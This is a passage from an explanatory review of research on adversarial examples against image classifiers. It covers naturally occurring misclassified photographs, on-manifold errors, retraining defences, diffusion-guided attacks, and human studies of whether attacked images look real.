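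If a classifier's wrong answer depends on only a few pixels, restoring the areas with visible artifacts may not correct it. People would have no reason to suspect those pixels, so they would not know to mark them.

This also complicates the test in which a researcher restores everything except the blob. Even if the blob alone keeps the answer at "8", other small sets of altered pixels might do the same, including inconspicuous ones. To check whether the blob is unusual, the researcher can keep an equal number of randomly chosen altered pixels instead and restore the rest. If the classifier still classifies the image as "8" just as often, many parts of the image can sustain the mistake, and the blob is only the part people notice.

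## Fooling a classifier without the artifacts

To find out whether an attacker could have fooled the classifier without an artifact, researchers need artifact-free images that fool the same classifier, because restoring pixels can't show this. They have looked for such images among ordinary photographs, in artificial problems where they know every realistic input, and in the output of newer image generators.

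### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

An unedited photograph can't contain a generator's artifacts. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 clear photographs that fool classifiers.

They downloaded photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from websites where users label their own pictures. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either classifier labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, then hand-picked clear photographs of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) passed the classifier test, though some of those were probably unclear or mislabelled. They kept 80 but say they could have selected hundreds more.

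The photographs also fooled classifiers that were not used to select them. DenseNet-121, another standard network, labelled only about 2% of them correctly, whereas standard classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The estimate is based on their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes, so other people might do worse.

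Many of the mistakes seem to come from ordinary features of the scene. The classifiers associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labeled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Training a network to resist small perturbations made it worse at classifying these photographs.

The hypothesis that artifacts are unavoidable is therefore false for these classifiers, at least when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. The photographs are unusual, but unusual scenes are natural variation rather than artifacts. Their FID from ordinary ImageNet photographs is about 50, compared with about 1 between two ordinary sets.

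Newer classifiers do much better. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) tested 962 models, and 801 of them got less than 30% of ImageNet-A right. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet got almost none right, but above that level the ImageNet-A score rose quickly. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent models on ImageNet and four harder variants, including ImageNet-A, and finds that PE-Core and SigLIP2, which learn from images paired with text, do best on average. Meta, which developed PE-Core, reported in 2025 that the largest version labels more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, which is about the level estimated for people.

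Such scores don't show that clean photographs can no longer fool the best models, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose these to fool ResNet-50. A fair test would repeat the selection against the newer model. If that model misclassified only 1% of the dragonfly photographs, about 800 candidates would still be left to check by hand.

### Errors on the data manifold

If a classifier mislabels an image on the data manifold, meaning one that could plausibly have come from the real collection, artifacts can't be the cause. A classifier's test error estimates how common these mistakes are. Dunn and colleagues put the error of the best digit classifiers at about 0.2%, so roughly one realistic digit in 500 fools them, and some of those are hard for people to read too. An attacker who picked realistic digits at random would seldom succeed, but a search might do much better.

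Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied such errors in an artificial problem where they knew the manifold exactly. Their data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to classify each point by the sphere it came from. Every point on either sphere is realistic by definition, and its distance from the centre determines the correct answer.

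One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A search that moved only along the spheres still found points that the network got wrong, so an attacker could find errors too rare to turn up in random testing.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away such errors can be on average. Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The table applies this to 500 dimensions.

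| Share of points the network gets wrong | z | Greatest average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.33 | 0.24 |

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so even the last distance is fairly short. Making errors 200,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit, because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. A cap that begins a little above the equator therefore contains very few points, but almost every point is near the cap.

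These distances don't apply to handwritten digits, which don't form a sphere and probably vary in far fewer than 500 independent ways. The limit also becomes weaker as the number of dimensions falls, so a digit classifier with very few errors might have none close to a typical digit.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for on-manifold errors in images of handwritten characters, clothing and synthetic letters whose exact generating process they knew. For the real images, they trained generative models to approximate the manifold. They then made small changes to the generator's inputs until the classifier misclassified the result, much as Song and colleagues did with a GAN.

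Stutz and colleagues found errors by searching on the manifold, but the search succeeded less often against classifiers trained on more images, which also had lower test error. Perturbation attacks, which usually leave the manifold, did not become less effective in the same way. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that test error measures.

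If they are right, there are fewer clean ways to fool a classifier as it gets better at its task, while there may still be many flawed ways. For a generator trained to fool an excellent digit classifier, adding a blob would then be easier than finding one of the few natural digits that the classifier gets wrong. The generator's reliance on the blob would be avoidable, although avoiding it could take a long search.

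### Retraining the classifier on the generator's images

If a generator depends on one particular artifact, teaching the classifier to ignore that artifact should stop the attack. Dunn and colleagues tried something close to this with handwritten digits. They repeated the following steps:

1. Reset the generator to its state before any adversarial finetuning.
2. Finetune it for 5,000 steps to fool the current classifier.
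3. Generate 80,000 images and add them, with their intended labels, to the classifier's training data.
4. Continue training the classifier until it gets almost all of the training images right.

In the first few rounds, finetuning raised the share of images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. It still did so after 30 rounds, by which time the training data included about 2.4 million generated images. The classifier had learned to handle the earlier attacks, but a freshly finetuned generator could still produce new ones that worked. Dunn and colleagues think the generator is unlikely to run out of new attacks, because nothing keeps it close to existing images.

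This suggests no single learned trick is necessary. If the generator had needed a blob in one corner, the classifier would probably have learned to ignore it within a round or two. But the generator might still have needed some artifact each time, such as a blob in a different corner or a patch of speckle.

The new images may also have been less realistic than those in the main experiment, because Dunn and colleagues raised the attack rate from 0.1 to 0.4, which tends to reduce realism. They did not ask people to judge the images from these rounds, so the apparent successes probably include some digits drawn wrongly.

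Wrongly drawn digits would also have affected the classifier. If a fifth of the 80,000 images added in each round showed the wrong digit, as in the main experiment, about 16,000 would have carried the wrong label. A classifier that has learned to label some clear 7s as 1s is easier to fool, which may have helped the generator in later rounds.

Dunn and colleagues tested the same kind of defence against Song and colleagues' search. They trained the classifier for 300 steps on batches of 64 images found by the search (19,200 images in total), and the attack quickly stopped working. Unlike finetuning, the search can only use images that a fixed generator already makes, so the classifier can learn to classify most of them correctly. This fits the idea that on-manifold errors run out sooner than other errors, although the fixed generator's images also had flaws.

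The experiment would be much more informative if people rated the realism of a sample from every round. If realism fell steadily while the attack kept working, the generator would probably be running out of ways to fool the classifier without visible artifacts. If realism stayed the same, the attack's success would not depend on steadily worse images.

### Steering a diffusion model

A better generator might fool the classifier without the flaws that GANs tend to produce. Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to estimate the noise. The trained model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

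An attacker can steer this process without retraining the model. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, describe a method called ScoreAG. At each step, it moves the noisy image x in the direction

∇ log p(x | y) + s ∇ log p(f(x̂) = t)

The first term points towards realistic images of the intended class y, and the second points towards images that the target classifier f would label as the wrong class t. The number s sets the strength of the attack, and when s is zero the model generates images normally. Because the classifier is meant for finished images, the method runs it on x̂, the model's current estimate of the finished image.

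The two terms can conflict, like the two losses in adversarial finetuning. But if the attack adds conspicuous noise early on, a diffusion model has many later steps in which it may remove the noise while keeping enough of the change to fool the classifier.

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) relies on this explicitly. After each denoising step, the method makes a small change that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, then continues denoising. The change is always smaller than the noise the model is handling at that step. When altering an existing photograph, the method also uses a Grad-CAM heat map to protect the main object, so most of the changes fall elsewhere.

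Chen and colleagues attacked the same robust face classifier that Song and colleagues attacked with a GAN. They raised the success rate from 91.1% to 99.1% and lowered the FID from 15.6 to 8.4. This is close to the "better generator" test, since the generator improved while the target stayed the same. The result suggests that an attacker could avoid many of the flaws in the GAN's faces. However, Chen and colleagues don't report either generator's FID without an attack, so we can't tell how many flaws the attacks added.

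They also altered ImageNet photographs to fool one ordinary classifier and three robust ones. The attack reduced the accuracy of all four to at most 0.6%. The altered photographs' FID was 20.9 for the ordinary classifier and 25.9 to 27.2 for the robust ones, so fooling a robust classifier seems to have made the images somewhat less realistic. They still had a much lower FID than images from a strong rival attack, which scored 48.9 to 49.5 against the same robust classifiers.

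### Choosing what counts as a small change

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, start from an existing image and treat the attack as drawing a sample from a product of two probability distributions:

p(adversarial image) ∝ exp(−c × fooling loss) × p(image resembles the original)

An image is likely only if it both fools the classifier and resembles the original. The number c sets the strength of the attack. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, much like the plain sum of losses that Dunn and colleagues tried. The main difference from older attacks is how the second factor measures resemblance.

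Attacks on a robust digit classifier tend to produce an overlapping shadow of the wrong digit when they use l2 distance to measure similarity to the original image. Zhang and colleagues replaced this distance with a generative model trained on shifted, rotated and gently warped versions of the original digit. A slanted or stretched 3 then counts as similar to the original, while a 3 with a faint 8 behind it does not. To weaken the shadow further, they also used a fooling loss that stops rewarding the attack once the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer.

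The table compares their method with three others on 1,800 digits each. All four attacked a digit classifier trained to resist perturbations.

| Method | People saw the original digit | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard perturbation attack | 88.4% | 25.3% |
| Same framework with l2 distance | 89.3% | 30.2% |
| Warping the image directly | 90.1% | 29.4% |
| Learned measure of resemblance | 92.6% | 100% |

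The 100% success rate is partly due to the method discarding samples that fail to fool the classifier. Even so, the method produced a readable adversarial digit for almost every pair of original and wrong class. Zhang and colleagues report visible shadows in the l2 version and signs of tampering in the warped images, but say their own method preserves the digits best. They did not ask people whether the digits looked real. If their description is accurate, the shadows are avoidable and resulted largely from the choice of distance measure.

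For photographs, they finetuned a diffusion model on each original and used it to attack an ordinary ResNet-50. People saw the original beside the altered version and had to say which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, people would be wrong half the time.

| Strength of the attack (c) | Fooled the classifier | People picked the wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.5% | 31.2% |
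| 10 | 88.4% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 25.4% |

People noticed the changes more often as the attack grew stronger, so the attack caused some of the visible damage. But quadrupling its strength lowered the rate of wrong picks by only about six points. Even at the weakest setting, the rate was 19 points below 50%, and much of that gap might come from the diffusion model itself. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by including images made with c set to zero.

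A recolouring attack called ACE fooled the classifier 91.2% of the time, about as often as the strongest setting, but people picked the wrong photograph in only 11.2% of its pairs. The flaws that give such an attack away are therefore at least partly avoidable.

Some changes that fool a classifier need not look like flaws. In one of Kollovieh and colleagues' examples, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's answer changed to hammerhead. The largest change to a pixel was 188 of the 255 brightness levels, far beyond the usual limits, but viewers would have no reason to expect a small fish in a photograph of a shark.

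Newer work extends these attacks beyond ordinary photographs. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) steers a model that generates laser scans of the kind self-driving cars use. Moderate steering did not make the scans much less realistic by the paper's statistical measures, but stronger steering moved them further from real data. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks systems that build road maps from camera images. Two AI models rated its images as closer to clean ones than images from a perturbation attack or a pasted patch.

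### Whether people accept the images as real

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER because most earlier studies had either used no human judges or tested them too loosely. The images from all six attacks they ran on a robust ResNet-50 failed to pass as real.

The researchers began with 2,966 photographs that the network labelled correctly, and kept only the altered versions that fooled it. Each participant passed a colour vision test and a check that they understood the task, then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants also saw six images meant to check that they were paying attention.

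Fazlija and colleagues required positive evidence that the average ratings of altered and real images were within 0.2 points of each other. Most studies test whether two groups differ, but failing to find a difference could just mean that the study had too few participants. The table shows how far each attack was from meeting the 0.2-point standard.

| Attack | Type | Fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
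|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP, Zhang and colleagues' method, had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the limit. The people who rated its images were also less sure about the real photographs, and they spent longer on each image than participants in most of the other experiments.

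AdvPP also fooled the network far less often than in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, where it succeeded at least 84% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the network was especially confident about, which would have made the attack harder, and the network's robust training probably did too. Of the six attacks, those that fooled the network more often tended to produce images that looked more altered, as we would expect if fooling this network usually takes a visible change. But six very different methods are too few to establish that it does.

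An attack with an average rating of −0.52 could still produce some images that nearly everyone takes for real. A single such image would show that this network can fail without visible artifacts. Fazlija and colleagues have published the ratings for each image, so other researchers could pick the most convincing ones and retest them with new participants.

SCOOTER also casts doubt on automatic measures of realism. By a measure closely related to FID, Natural Color Fool's images were the closest to real photographs and AdvPP's were the furthest, the opposite of what people thought. This weakens the evidence for AdvDiffuser, which rests on FID and similar scores. GPT-4o recognised 95% of Natural Color Fool's images as modified but only 29% of AdvPP's, so a favourable rating from an AI judge, like those the road images received, doesn't show that people would be fooled.

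### Whether the attack or the generator causes the remaining flaws

Fazlija and colleagues report that, among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack often smoothed the photographs' textures unnaturally and damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced entirely new images that only vaguely resembled the originals, with abstract-looking objects and little background detail.

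Some of these flaws could easily come from the diffusion models. An image generator can garble text or simplify a background without anyone trying to fool a classifier. SCOOTER compares the attacked images only with real photographs, so it can't separate flaws caused by the diffusion model from flaws caused by the attack. Asking people to rate images made by each method with its attack switched off would show how much of the gap from real photographs exists without the attack.

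Kollovieh and colleagues included a control of this kind. Sixty people labelled 200 small images from the CIFAR-10 classes, 50 in each of four groups. An image counted as correctly labelled if the most common label matched its intended class.

| Images | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Real photographs altered by the attack | 2% | 94% |
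| Generated with the attack | 0% | 70% |

People read 94% of the generated images correctly without an attack but only 70% with one. With 50 images in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack was weak, with s set to only 0.125, but at first sight it made the generated images much harder to recognise.

But the researchers kept an attacked image only if it fooled the classifier, and they did not select the unattacked images this way. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 generated images are unrecognisable or show the wrong object, with or without the attack, and that the classifier never assigns these to the intended class. If the attack also fools the classifier on 141 of the other 940, there will be 201 apparent successes. People will identify 141 of these correctly, or 70%, even though the attack made no image harder to identify.

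If the attack instead fooled the classifier on 470 of the 940 good images, people would read 470 of 530 correctly, or 89%. A result of 70% would then mean the attack had damaged many of the images. Kollovieh and colleagues call the drop in the classifier's accuracy at this strength substantial, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The participants only named the object, so the study doesn't measure realism. A horse with a distorted leg would still count as a horse. Altering real photographs barely affected recognition, which suggests that keeping the object recognizable is harder when the model has to generate the whole image.

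Dunn and colleagues' control has the opposite weakness, since it included only images the classifier got wrong. The next table shows which groups people judged in each of the three studies.

| Study and measure | All images, no attack | Fooling images, no attack | Fooling images, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues: judges failed to pick out the image among ten | – | 53% | 50% |
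| Kollovieh and colleagues: people saw the intended class | 94% | – | 70% |
| Fazlija and colleagues: average rating of AdvPP's images | – | – | −0.52 |

A study that reported the same measure in all three columns could separate the causes. A drop from the first column to the second would mean that the classifier makes more of its mistakes on flawed images. A further drop to the third would mean that the attack adds flaws of its own. Comparing the first column with real photographs would show how many flaws the generator produces without an attack.
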